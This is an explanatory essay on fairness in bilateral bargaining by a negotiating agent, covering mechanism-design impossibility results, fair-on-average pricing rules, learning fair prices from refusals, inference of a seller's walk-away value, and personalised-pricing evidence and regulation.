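Van Damme and Lang consider requiring that both sides expect the same gain over their disagreement payoffs, whatever their private values. A seller whose alternative is $20 better would then have to end up $20 better off, which an efficient rule can't allow. When the alternatives are independent, the requirement rules out a deal in every case except possibly the one in which both parties have their lowest possible alternatives.

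In the bicycle example, let g be the gain everyone expects and q the chance that a seller who reports $40 sells. If the seller who values the bicycle at $20 reports $40, she gets what the $40 seller gets, plus $20 whenever the sale goes through, because the bicycle is worth $20 less to her. She therefore expects g + 20q from lying and g from honesty. Honesty is best for her only if q is zero, which means the $40 seller never sells. If money changes hands only in a sale, that seller gains nothing, so g must be zero for everyone. But then the $20 seller can't sell either, since her sale would create a gain of $80, which somebody would have to receive.

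Allowing payments without a sale lets some of the deals go through. Suppose the buyer pays $40 for the bicycle if the seller reports a walk-away value of $20. If she reports $40, he gives her $20 and she keeps the bicycle. An honest seller gains $20 either way. If the two kinds of seller are equally common, the buyer gains $60 half of the time and loses $20 the other half, an average gain of $20. Both sides therefore expect the same gain, and the seller can't do better by lying, but half of the worthwhile sales don't happen, and the buyer still pays $20 each time.

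Most people who call for an equal split want only that the two sides of a deal gain the same amount from it. This is a weaker demand than the one above, and the agent gives up less to meet it.

### Refusing one deal in five

Suppose the agent pays $60 to a seller who reports $20 and $70 to a seller who reports $40, but completes the second purchase only with probability q. A seller whose walk-away value is $20 gains $60 − $20 = $40 if she reports it honestly. If she reports $40, she gains $70 − $20 = $50 when the sale goes through, so her expected gain is 50q dollars. She can't gain by lying only if 40 ≥ 50q, so q can be at most 0.8. The agent must therefore refuse at least 20 percent of the deals with sellers who report $40, even though each deal would help both sides.

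At q = 0.8, the seller at $40 expects to gain $24. If she reported $20, she would be certain to sell for $60 but would gain only $20, so she is honest too. Both sides gain the same amount in every completed deal. But a seller at $20 expects to gain $40, compared with $24 for a seller at $40, so this rule doesn't meet the stricter requirement that all parties expect the same gain.

If both kinds of seller are equally common, refusals reduce the average surplus from $70 to $64. The seller who needs only $20 has a reason to lie, but she loses nothing. The loss falls on the principal and on the seller who needs $40, who would have told the truth anyway.

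Van Damme and Lang note that even a small chance of failure allows a rule to respond to private alternatives. The response shrinks with that chance, however, so refusing fewer deals makes the split less equal. If the agent still pays $60 on a report of $20 and refuses 5 percent of the sellers who claim $40, it can pay the rest of those sellers at most about $62.10, far short of the $70 that an equal split requires.

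With more possible values, the agent has to refuse more deals. Suppose the seller's walk-away value s could be any amount from $20 to $100. If she raises her report by a dollar, the midpoint price rises by fifty cents, which she collects with probability q, the chance of a sale. To remove the temptation to overstate, q must fall by enough to lose her the same amount on average. She gains (100 − s)/2 from a sale, so q has to fall by q/(100 − s) for each extra dollar she reports. This works if q is proportional to the surplus, 100 − s, which here gives q = (100 − s)/80. A seller at $40 then sells three times in four, and a seller at $90 one time in eight.

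*Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) gives a version in which both values are private. The price is the midpoint of the two reports. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of a deal is the amount by which the buyer's report exceeds the seller's. If both values are spread evenly over that range, the average gain is the integral of t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, where t is the gap between the values, which comes to 1/12. The average surplus available is 1/6, so honest, equal splits lose half of the possible gain. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, the parties kept about 84 percent of the possible gain, but their offers were dishonest and the splits were mostly unequal.

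All these rules have a practical weakness, which is that the two sides can negotiate again after a refusal. Once the seller has reported $40 and the agent has drawn a refusal, both know that a sale at $70 would gain each of them $30, so the agent has a reason to write to her again the next morning. If she expects this, the refusal no longer deters her from lying. Van Damme and Lang therefore regard efficiency as indispensable whenever the parties can renegotiate, and for the same reason they reject even rules that rarely fail. I think they are right about most private sales, where nothing stops the two sides from talking again, but a platform could make a refusal final by permanently closing the conversation.

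Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, use delays instead of refusals. The parties trade at the midpoint of their reported values, immediately if the surplus is the largest possible and later if it is smaller. The share of the deal's value that remains after the wait must be proportional to the surplus. For a seller at $40, when the largest possible surplus is $80, the wait must reduce the deal's value by a quarter. If both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year, they must wait about 2.7 years to trade the used bicycle.

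Waiting creates the same temptation, because once both sides have reported, they would rather trade at once. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that a game of alternating offers can still support their rule without any commitment. If one party departs from the schedule, the other concludes that this party would accept the worst possible terms and leaves it none of the surplus. The equilibrium is consistent, but it requires people to draw a harsh conclusion from a sensible suggestion to trade sooner.

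### When a deal may not be worth making

So far an efficient truthful rule has been easy to find, because the agent could pay every seller $65. This stops working if the parties don't know whether there is any surplus. Suppose both values could be anywhere from $0 to $100. A fixed price of $65 then prevents a sale between a buyer at $60 and a seller at $20, and another between a buyer at $90 and a seller at $70.

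Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule solves this problem. Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, list the four properties that cannot hold together:

- Each side does best on average by reporting honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.
- The parties trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

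None of these concerns how the parties should divide the gain, so efficiency fails here even without a fairness requirement. In van Damme and Lang's setting, by contrast, many truthful rules are efficient, and the only problem is that they ignore the private alternatives.

One rule makes honesty safe by having the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both can safely tell the truth, and each gains the whole surplus. But if the buyer values the item at $100 and the seller values it at $20, the buyer pays $20 and the seller receives $100, so an outsider has to contribute $80. When both values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the subsidy averages about $16.67 per pair, which is as much as the trades themselves create. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient, truthful and voluntary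 rule can work with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some deals with a small surplus. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that when a buyer and seller trade, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least $50 on average. Among all pairs with something to gain, the average difference is about $33. No bargaining procedure can avoid this loss if the parties play an equilibrium and can decline to take part.

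The theorem assumes that each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range and that the two ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that it can fail when only a few values are possible. If the seller's value is $1 or $4 and the buyer's is $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile deal. Even a small chance of the values in between restores the impossibility.

The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whatever else happens. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. In a later version, they add that large enough risk aversion or wealth effects also make it possible. This could matter for a house, but the price of a used bicycle is probably too small a part of most people's wealth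 for it to matter there.

### Why posted prices survive

In the sealed-offer game, someone does best by being honest with the mediator only if they expect the other side to be honest and have the right beliefs about its possible values. An agent rarely knows what a stranger believes about buyers, so it might prefer a rule under which each side does best by being honest, whatever the other side reports.

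*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that posted prices are essentially the only such rules. Someone sets a price in advance, and the parties trade if both accept it. If the posted price is $65, a seller who would accept $20 can't raise it by claiming to need more, but she could lose the sale.

If the outcome doesn't involve chance, there is a fairly simple reason so few other rules reward honesty. Hold the buyer's report fixed, and suppose two different reports by the seller both lead to a sale but at different prices. She would always make the report with the higher price, so the price can't depend on her report. By the same argument, it can't depend on the buyer's. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, there is a single price for both of them, and it can't depend on either report.

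Čopič and Ponsatí extend the result to rules that involve chance. If such a rule is truthful, needs no subsidy and lets either side walk away once the price is known, it gives the parties the same expected gains as a posted price drawn at random. Crawford studies traders who reason only a limited number of steps ahead, and finds that only random posted prices keep them honest if nobody can observe how far each one reasons.

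This applies even to the rule that refuses deals in proportion to the surplus. Suppose the agent draws a price at random between $20 and $100, with every price equally likely, and offers it once. The seller at $20 always accepts and gets $60 on average. The seller at $40 accepts three times in four and gets $70 on average when she does. These are the same midpoint prices and chances of a sale as before, but the seller only has to say yes or no, without stating her walk-away value.

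A posted price loses some deals, but McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Large groups can lose less. Xu and colleagues consider two football clubs trading the use of a pitch, where all the members of a club share the same outcome and the same payment. If the buying club's members value the pitch more on average, a vote at a price set in advance approaches full efficiency as the clubs grow.

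For the bicycle, where the agent knows that a deal is worthwhile, a fixed price of $65 loses none of the surplus. Van Damme and Lang point out that a constant rule like this requires no disclosure, which is useful when a person's alternatives are sensitive. The seller keeps her finances private and gets either 56 or 42 percent of the surplus, depending on her walk-away value, which the agent never learns. A random price can split the surplus much less evenly. If the agent draws $25, a seller whose walk-away value is $20 accepts and gains $5, while the principal gains $75.

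## Can a division be fair on average instead of in each deal?

A random price of $25 for the bicycle gives the principal nearly all of the surplus. But before the draw, the principal and the seller, whose walk-away value is $20, could each expect to gain $40, so the procedure favoured neither of them. A rule is fair on average, or what economists call fair ex ante, if it divides the expected gains fairly before anyone knows the private values. This is a weaker requirement than an equal split in each deal, which a truthful rule can achieve only by refusing worthwhile deals.

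### One price for many buyers

Suppose a seller offers a sewing pattern as a digital file, which costs her nothing to copy. Her visitors' walk-away values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. She posts one price for everybody, so no visitor can gain by misstating a value. Babaioff and colleagues use a case like this because only the buyer's walk-away value is private.

If the price is a fraction p of $100, a share 1 − p of the visitors buy, so the seller gains p(1 − p) per visitor on average. The buyers' gains range evenly from 0 to 1 − p, so the average gain per visitor, counting those who don't buy, is (1 − p)²/2. The two averages are equal when p = 1/3, a price of $33.33. Each side then gains 2/9 of $100 on average, or $22.22. Together they get 89 percent of the possible gain, which is $50 per visitor if the file is free and everyone takes it.

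Individual sales differ from the average. The seller gains $33.33 from each sale, but a visitor who would pay $40 gains $6.67, a sixth of the surplus from her purchase, while one who would pay $100 gains $66.67, or two thirds. A third of the visitors would pay less than $33.33, and they get nothing, although a copy for them would cost nothing. The averages match because some buyers' large gains offset others' small ones, but the visitor at $40 receives none of the large gains.

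### When equal averages waste the surplus

With other populations, the loss from requiring equal average gains is far more than 11 percent. Suppose the chance that a visitor would pay at least p dollars is 1/p, for every price from $1 up to some maximum K. Economists call this the equal-revenue distribution, because every price in that range brings the seller the same average revenue, p × 1/p = $1. No truthful rule can get her more than $1 on average, so if both sides must gain the same on average, their average gains add up to at most $2, as Babaioff and colleagues point out. But the possible gain is the visitors' average value, 1 + ln K, which grows without limit as K rises.

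If K is $1,000, the possible gain is about $7.91 per visitor. At a price of about $368, the seller and the visitor each gain $1 on average, but only one visitor in 368 would buy. At a price of $1, every visitor would buy, the seller would still gain $1, and the visitors would gain $6.91 on average. Raising the price to $368 therefore equalizes the average gains by lowering the visitors' gain by $5.91, without raising the seller's. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few people who ask for an equal split intend it.

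Requiring equal average gains can even hurt both sides. Babaioff and colleagues construct a population for which every truthful rule that meets this requirement leaves both the seller and the buyers with a tiny fraction of what they could hope for. Both sides would prefer to let a coin toss decide who names the price.

### Equal fractions of an ideal

Babaioff and colleagues propose adapting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. The two sides' ideal gains are equal when both values are known, but can differ when values are hidden. With hidden values, a side's ideal gain is the most that any truthful rule could get it on average. The seller of the file does best at a price of $50, where half of the visitors buy and she gains $25 on average. The visitors do best when the file is free, gaining $50 on average.

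The Kalai-Smorodinsky condition requires both sides to get the same fraction of these ideals. At a price of $20, the seller averages $16 and the visitors average $32, each 64 percent of that side's ideal. Together they realise 96 percent of the possible gain.

The three standard solutions therefore no longer agree on a price:

| Standard, applied to average gains | Price | Seller's average gain | Visitors' average gain | Share of possible gain |
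|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $33.33 | $22.22 | $22.22 | 89% |
| Nash (largest product) | $25.00 | $18.75 | $28.13 | 94% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $20.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 | 96% |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky condition avoids waste by allowing unequal gains. In the equal-revenue example with K at $1,000, it leads to a price of about $0.89. At that price every visitor buys, so no surplus is lost, but the visitors gain nearly eight times as much as the seller. Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026), in *Repeated Bilateral Trade*, object that each ideal measures what one side could get if the other side's payoff did not matter, even though both sides compete for the same surplus.

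The seller's ideal is low because she can't tell which visitors would pay a lot. If she could, she would charge each visitor their full value and average $50, and the condition would then divide the gain equally. Visitors therefore get a larger share because they can hide their values and she can't hide hers. This is another reason for doubt, since it is hard to see why being able to hide a value should entitle anyone to more.

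### How much of the gain survives

The condition does come with guarantees. Babaioff and colleagues compare the gain under a fair rule with the gain under the best truthful rule of any kind, and ask how bad the comparison can get:

| Setting | Fair rules can always reach | No fair rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| Any seller and any buyer | 50% | 50% |
| Seller's value zero, buyers regular | 85.1% | 87.7% |
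| Seller's value zero, buyers with a monotone hazard rate | 91.3% | 94.4% |

A population of buyers is regular if, each time the seller lowers her price to reach another slice of them, that slice adds no more revenue than the one before. The stricter monotone hazard rate condition requires that, as the price rises, the buyers still willing to pay drop out at a rate that never falls. Evenly spread values meet both conditions. A single posted price is enough for these populations, though the last step in deriving the figures of 85.1 and 91.3 percent is a numerical calculation.

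The 50 percent guarantee needs a different rule, because for some populations no single price can achieve it. Suppose a few buyers would pay an enormous amount, and the seller's ideal is to sell only to them. A price that ordinary buyers can afford gives her a small fraction of that ideal, and a very high price gives the buyers a small fraction of theirs. A fair posted price may realise almost none of the possible gain.

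So Babaioff and colleagues let chance decide who names the price. With probability λ the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and otherwise the buyer does. The argument for the guarantee is short:

- With a fair coin, each side gets its ideal half of the time and never loses the other half, so each averages at least half of its ideal.
- If one side gets a smaller fraction than the other, shift the odds in its favour. Its fraction rises from a starting point of at least one half, and at some odds the two fractions meet.
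- No truthful rule can create a larger gain than the two ideals added together. If both sides get at least half of their ideals, they realise at least half of what the best truthful rule could.

For the sewing pattern, the seller has a four in seven chance of making the offer. When she makes it, she asks $50. When the visitor makes it, he offers $0 and she accepts. Each side averages 57 percent of its ideal, compared with 64 percent at a posted price of $20. One side also dictates the terms of every sale. The seller gives the file away three times in seven, and the rule counts as fair because she might have been the one to make the offer.

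The guarantees are also weaker than they look when the seller's value is private too, because even the best truthful rule then loses some deals. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) reports that this rule keeps half of the full gain in the worst case. A fair rule is guaranteed only half of what the best truthful rule keeps, so in the worst case its guarantee covers only 25 percent of the full gain.

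The condition is useful when an agent is strong enough to dictate the rule. If a regulator, or the agent's own instructions, allowed only truthful rules that meet the condition, the ratio between the two sides' average gains would be fixed, so the agent could raise its principal's average only by raising the counterpart's in the same proportion. Babaioff and colleagues show that even a monopolist who picks her favourite rule under this restriction reaches the same guarantees, whereas an unrestricted monopolist may realise almost none of the possible gain.

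### Learning a fair price from refusals

All of this assumes everyone knows how the private values are distributed. Someone who buys one bicycle doesn't know that, but a platform that handles thousands of sales might learn it. In *Fair Online Bilateral Trade* (2024), Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study a platform that posts a price to a new buyer and seller each time and sees only whether each accepts. They score a sale by the smaller of the buyer's and seller's gains, which they call the fair gain from trade, and look for the price with the highest average score.

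This differs from comparing average gains because the platform scores each sale before averaging, so a sale lopsided towards the buyer can't offset one lopsided towards the seller.

A platform that maximises the total gain can do badly by this measure. Suppose every buyer would pay $100, and sellers need either $0 or $90, with equal probability. Any price from $90 to $100 lets every deal happen and produces an average total gain of $55, but the smaller of the two sides' gains averages at most $5. At a price of $50, the average total falls only to $50, and the smaller gain averages $25. The sellers who need $90 lose out, because they never sell. A deal that leaves one side with no gain scores the same as no deal.

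The platform can't observe the smaller gain, because a buyer who accepts $60 might have paid $61 or $100. Bachoc and colleagues show how to estimate its average from acceptance rates instead. At a price of $60, both sides gain at least $15 exactly when the seller would accept $45 and the buyer would pay $75. If buyers' and sellers' values are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two separate chances. The platform can offer $45 to sellers on some days and $75 to buyers on others, then multiply the two acceptance rates. Repeating this for every amount and adding up the results gives the average smaller gain at $60, even if the platform has never posted that price.

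The procedure posts each of a range of prices once, computes their scores, and uses the price with the best score from then on. With a million pairs, it uses the first 10,000 to test prices. The total shortfall compared with the best fixed price grows roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2/3, and no method does substantially better. The average shortfall per pair therefore shrinks slowly, and the platform needs about a thousand times as many pairs to make it ten times smaller.

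If the values are not independent, the platform may never learn the fair price. Bachoc and colleagues prove this with two markets that contain the same people. In dollars, the sellers need $0, $37.50 or $62.50, and the buyers would pay $37.50, $62.50 or $100:

| | Seller at $0 meets buyer at | Seller at $37.50 meets buyer at | Seller at $62.50 meets buyer at | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | $62.50 | $37.50 | $100 | $31.25 |
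| Market B | $37.50 | $100 | $62.50 | $68.75 |

At every price, the pattern of acceptances and refusals is the same in both markets, so the platform can't learn which one it is in from any amount of data. Whatever it does, it loses at least $2.08 per pair on average in one of them. This is a serious limit for second-hand goods, because owners of better bicycles want more for them and buyers will pay more for them. The two values therefore tend to rise together unless the platform can sort the bicycles by quality first.

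The traders keep their true values private. If both revealed them after each sale, the platform could learn the best price for any distribution, and learn it faster.

The smaller gain is only one way to score a sale. Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann ask which scores are defensible at all, and impose three requirements:

- The score of an unequal division is the equal gain per side that would be just as good, judged on a common scale of social welfare.
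- If both gains double, so does the score.
- A division in which one side takes everything scores zero.

For gains x and y, the only scores that meet these requirements are ((x^λ + y^λ)/2)^(1/λ), where λ is negative, and the limit as λ approaches zero, √(xy), which ranks divisions the same way Nash's product does. As λ approaches negative infinity, the score approaches the smaller gain. The paper associates this limit with John Rawls, the philosopher who judged arrangements by how the worst-off fare. If an $80 surplus is split into $60 and $20, the score is about $34.64 in the Nash limit, $30 at λ = −1 and $20 in the Rawls limit. An equal split always scores $40.

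Every score in the family is therefore highest at the midpoint when the values are known. The scores differ only in how much inequality they allow in order to keep more deals or serve a mixed population. For the bicycle, with the seller equally likely to need $20 or $40, the difference is slight. The smaller gain averages $30 at any price from $60 to $70, and the Nash score is highest at about $65.70. A platform can also put off choosing a score, since one round of exploration is enough to find a good price for all of them. Learning is still slow, and the values must still be independent.

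An agent without a platform's records may have only a few past sales to go on. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller or buyer who sets the price that would have earned most against a sample of the other side's values. If the right side sets the price, the parties realise on average at least 1/25.2 of the possible gain, about 4 percent, compared with 1/3.15, about 32 percent, when the distribution is fully known. These are guarantees for the worst populations, and typical results should be much better, but they include no fairness requirement. An agent that also had to work out both sides' ideals from the same small sample could easily get the fair price wrong.

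### Whose average?

Even with perfect data, somebody has to decide which population to average over. That choice changes the fair price for a visitor who would pay $90 for the sewing pattern. If the seller averages over all visitors, the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition gives a price of $20. If the seller's agent counts only visitors from a site for professional tailors, whose values are spread evenly between $50 and $100, the seller's ideal is $50 per visitor and the visitors' ideal is $75. The fair price is then $30, which gives each side 60 percent of its ideal. If the agent counts only this visitor and knows her value, both ideals are $90 and the fair price is the midpoint, $45.

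All three prices meet the same condition, but it doesn't determine which population the agent should use. A seller's agent will prefer to put a keen buyer in a narrow group, and the buyer's agent will prefer a broad one. People could settle this in advance, for example by requiring one price for everyone who visits, but that is a further judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the averages.

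The visitor at $40 has a different complaint. At $33.33 she gains $6.67, and she already knew her value when she saw the price, so the usual defence, which compares the rule to insurance, doesn't apply. Someone whose house never burns down can't complain about her premiums because she agreed to them before she knew whether it would. If people agreed to pricing rules before they knew their values, the comparison would work, but they could then do better than any of the prices above. Each visitor could pay $25 to enter and then take the file for free, which would give both sides an average gain of $25 and lose no sales. This plan fails because a visitor who knows that the file is worth $10 to her won't pay $25. Babaioff and colleagues rightly require that nobody expects to lose once she knows her own value. Their fairness condition therefore judges a rule as if people didn't yet know their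 values, even though they do know them when they decide whether to take part.

Babaioff and colleagues conclude that no trade is possible if the condition applies after each visitor has learned her value, so that every visitor must get the same fraction of her own ideal. For a visitor with value v, the ideal is a free copy, worth v. If each visitor gains a fraction a of that, her gain must rise by a dollars for each extra dollar of value. Under a truthful rule, this happens only if every visitor gets the file with probability a. That chance is already worth av to her, so she can't pay anything for it. The seller then gains nothing, so the seller's fraction is zero, and a must be zero as well.

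Older theories also start from people who know their own values, but require something weaker. Harsanyi and Selten (1972) extended Nash's product to bargainers with private information. Their product includes each party's expected gain at each value it might have, weighted by how likely that value is. Myerson's neutral bargaining solution of 1984 starts from a lottery over who dictates the terms, much like the random offers above. Salamanca Lugo's *An Egalitarian Value for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* illustrates Myerson's solution with a project that costs $10. The project is worth $10 to one person and either $10 or $5 to the other, and only the second person knows which. If lying were impossible, the solution would give each person half of what he could get as dictator, which here means an equal split of the surplus in both cases.

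But people can lie, and under that division a person who values the project at $10 would expect $7.50 from claiming to value it at $5 and only $5 from telling the truth. Myerson's general method addresses this incentive by comparing the parties' gains on an adjusted scale, called virtual utility, which magnifies the difference between a party's true value and the values of those who would be tempted to claim it. The method accounts for the fact that people already know their own values when they bargain. But it still requires the probability of every possible value, and an agent would have trouble explaining to a seller why her fair share depends on what other people might pretend.

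How much this matters to someone depends on how often she trades. If a shop sells thousands of files, its gains will settle near the average. So may the gains of a customer who buys from it every week, if her value varies from one purchase to the next. Someone who sells one bicycle every ten years makes too few sales for her gains to average out. If the price comes out at $25, she has no claim against a rule that is fair on average, because such a rule doesn't guarantee anything about a single sale.

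## Can an agent estimate the walk-away value, and what does that cost the other side?

Population averages are a poor guide to one seller's walk-away value. To give her half of the surplus, an agent can try to estimate that value from what it knows about similar people and from how she behaves in the talks. It can do this without her consent or an honest answer from her, and she may never find out.

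### From similar sellers to this one

Suppose records of similar sales suggest that half the sellers would accept no less than $20 and the other half no less than $40. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior. A completed sale at $60 shows only that the seller's minimum was $60 or less, so the useful records come from sellers who were offered different prices and refused some of them.

The agent now offers $50. Both kinds of seller would gain from accepting, but some hold out for more. Suppose 30 percent of sellers who need $20 refuse, and 80 percent of those who need $40. In a group of 100 sellers with 50 of each kind, 15 who need $20 and 40 who need $40 would refuse. If this seller refuses, the chance that she needs $40 is 40 in 55, or 73 percent. The average walk-away value among those who refuse is about $34.55, and the midpoint between that and the principal's $100 is about $67.

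The agent can use delay and wording in the same way, multiplying the odds by how common each clue is among sellers who need $40 relative to those who need $20. After the refusal, the odds that the seller needs $40 rather than $20 are 8 to 3. If sellers who need $40 are one and a half times as likely to take more than a day to reply, a slow reply raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the price to $68. If she then writes that the bicycle must be gone by Saturday, and that remark is three times as common among sellers who need $20, the odds fall to 4 to 3 and the price to about $65.71. This method is correct only if the clues are independent among sellers of the same kind. A busy seller may refuse an offer without much thought and also reply late, and the agent would then count one cause twice.

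No seller in the example needs exactly $34.55. At the resulting price of $67.27, a seller who needs $20 gets 59 percent of the surplus, and one who needs $40 gets 45 percent.

The test offer also costs the seller money if she accepts it. At $50, a seller who needs $20 gains $30 of an $80 surplus, and one who needs $40 gains $10 of $60. To split the surplus equally on its best estimate, the agent would have to raise its price to about $62 after she had agreed to $50, which few human buyers would do.

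### When sellers see it coming

A seller who needs $20 and knows how the agent reasons will not accept $50. Accepting gains her $30, while refusing brings a new offer of about $67 and a gain of $47. As more of these sellers refuse, a refusal becomes weaker evidence that the seller needs $40. If 60 percent of them refuse, the chance that a refuser needs $40 drops to 57 percent and the price drops to $65.71. If every seller of both kinds refuses, the agent returns to even odds and pays everyone $65. That is still more than $50, so a seller who needs $20 always does better by refusing. An efficient truthful rule could have offered the same flat price of $65 from the start.

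The agent could discourage bluffing by sometimes walking away after a refusal. If the second offer is $67.27, a seller who needs $20 prefers to accept $50 only if the agent walks away at least 37 percent of the time. But the agent can't tell which sellers are bluffing, so it would also lose more than a third of its deals with sellers who need $40 and refuse.

Sellers can also make delay unreliable as evidence of their walk-away value. Bergemann and colleagues cite research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers got lower prices. Software loses nothing by imitating patience, but a person who answers every message within a minute probably reveals something about theirs.

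A seller can't easily change where she lives, what she has bought, or whether she is about to move house just for a negotiation, so this evidence is harder to distort. As sellers become more strategic, an agent that wants a good estimate has to rely more on such personal data and less on the negotiation itself. People also object most to this kind of inference.

### A fair $60 and an offer of $21

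Once the agent is sure that the seller needs only $20, it can offer $60 and split the gain equally, or it can offer $21. The lower offer is worth $39 more to the agent's principal if the seller accepts.

Even when the agent uses its estimates fairly, some sellers are paid less because of them. If the agent knew nothing about individual sellers, it would pay everyone $65. If it learns that a seller's walk-away value is $20, it pays her $60, and if it learns that the value is $40, it pays her $70. A seller with a low walk-away value therefore has a reason to keep the agent from estimating it, even if she trusts the agent completely.

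The seller has much more to lose if the agent exploits the estimate. Suppose the agent makes one final offer and cares only about its principal's gain. Either kind of seller will accept $41 for the bicycle, which gains the principal $59. Only a seller who needs $20 will accept $21, which gains him $79. The lower offer is therefore better for him only when the agent is more than about 75 percent sure that the seller needs $20. At even odds the agent offers $41, and a seller who needs $20 gains $21. Once the agent is sure that she needs $20, it offers $21 and she gains $1, which is $20 less.

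The seller can't tell from the offer whether the agent is using its estimate to split the gain equally or to exploit her. If she needs $20, an offer of $21 that looks exploitative is an equal split when the principal would pay at most $22, and an offer of $60 that looks generous could come from an exploitative agent that wrongly thought she needed $59. To tell the difference, she would need to know both the principal's limit and the agent's estimate, and she knows neither.

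### How good are the estimates?

The best-known field evidence comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023), a study with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which charged small employers $99 a month. In a first experiment, new customers saw randomly assigned prices from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used machine learning to relate customers' decisions to the information they had entered at registration, then calculated personalised prices and tested them in a second experiment. Charging everybody the best single price would have raised profit by 55 percent over the $99 price, and personalisation added another 19 percent. Consumers as a whole lost from personalisation, although more than 60 percent of them benefited.

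The two increases compound to about 84 percent. Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, an opinion piece by sponsors of a New York bill against the practice, gives that figure and attributes it to the use of data on location, industry and employer benefits. But most of the increase came from discovering that $99 was too low for everybody, and applying that finding required no personal data.

An extra 19 percent is still a lot of money for a few answers on a form, and it shows that such answers carry information about willingness to pay. It doesn't show that the estimate was close for any particular customer, since nobody observes her true limit, only whether she bought at one price. Even a rough sorting of customers into keener and less keen groups can raise profit.

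Other reports of personalised prices are weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) describes a test by Consumer Reports and two partner groups, in which nearly 400 volunteers in four cities filled identical baskets on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About 74 percent of the items had at least two prices, and some differed by as much as 23 percent. Instacart, which ended the programme in December 2025, said it had assigned the prices at random. If so, it had not estimated anyone's limit. But ZipRecruiter's estimates also began with random prices, and a shopper who sees one price can't tell whether it is random or based on an estimate.

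New York's City Council cites a television whose price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the shopper pulled into the store's parking lot, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. A shopper who has already made the drive has more to lose by leaving empty-handed, so the increase could reflect an inference about her walk-away value. The price would also jump this way if the retailer charged one price online and another in its stores.

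Language models can draw on ordinary writing as well as forms and locations. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, matched the human annotators' labels on its first guess about 85 percent of the time, and current models are far more capable. But a seller's income is only loosely related to the lowest price she would accept for a bicycle, since a rich seller may want the shed cleared and a poor one may need the bicycle to get to work.

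Tests closer to the problem use simulated counterparts, whose true walk-away values the experimenters know. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the counterpart has a walk-away value, a degree of urgency from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, but the agent sees only the counterpart's prices and messages. Separating urgency from the walk-away value makes sense because an urgent seller may concede quickly without being willing to accept a lower final price. An agent that takes her fast concessions as a sign of a low walk-away value would underestimate it.

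*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can work out how much their partner cares about price and other features of a deal, a slightly different question from estimating the walk-away value. Agents without a list of the partner's preferences inferred them from the conversation better than chance, and buyers who had the list scored above 0.7 for accuracy by the middle of the talks. But the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. The agents made little use of what they knew about their partners, either to reach a fairer deal or to exploit them.

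That offers a counterpart little reassurance, because an agent can profit from a hidden value without ever writing down an estimate of it. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, effective negotiators charged different buyers different prices through a sequence of offers. If a seller opens high and lowers its price slowly, the keenest buyers accept early and pay more, while the others buy later for less.

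### What the law restricts

American law has so far dealt mainly with businesses that estimate what consumers will pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, calls this personalized pricing, and critics call it surveillance pricing. The agency began a study in 2024 using its power to compel answers from companies, and it released staff summaries in January 2025. National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* recounts that two commissioners dissented from the release because staff hadn't finished gathering facts. Staff acknowledged in the summaries that much work remained on how the practice affects prices. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide details of their practices.

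In the meantime, the agency proposed an enforcement policy in August 2026. The agency says it has no power to ban personalised prices in all circumstances, but that hiding them can be deceptive or unfair. According to National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), companies would have to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and from what kinds of data. The agency singles out the practice of advertising a "special price" that is higher because of the customer's inferred willingness to pay. That customer faces the same problem as the bicycle seller, since she can't tell from the price how the firm used its estimate of what she would pay.

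New York State already requires a notice that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as quoted in PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes*. Violations cost up to $1,000 each, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Retailers challenged the notice as compelled speech. A federal judge upheld it as reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and not unduly burdensome, and the retailers' appeal was pending in April, according to *Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

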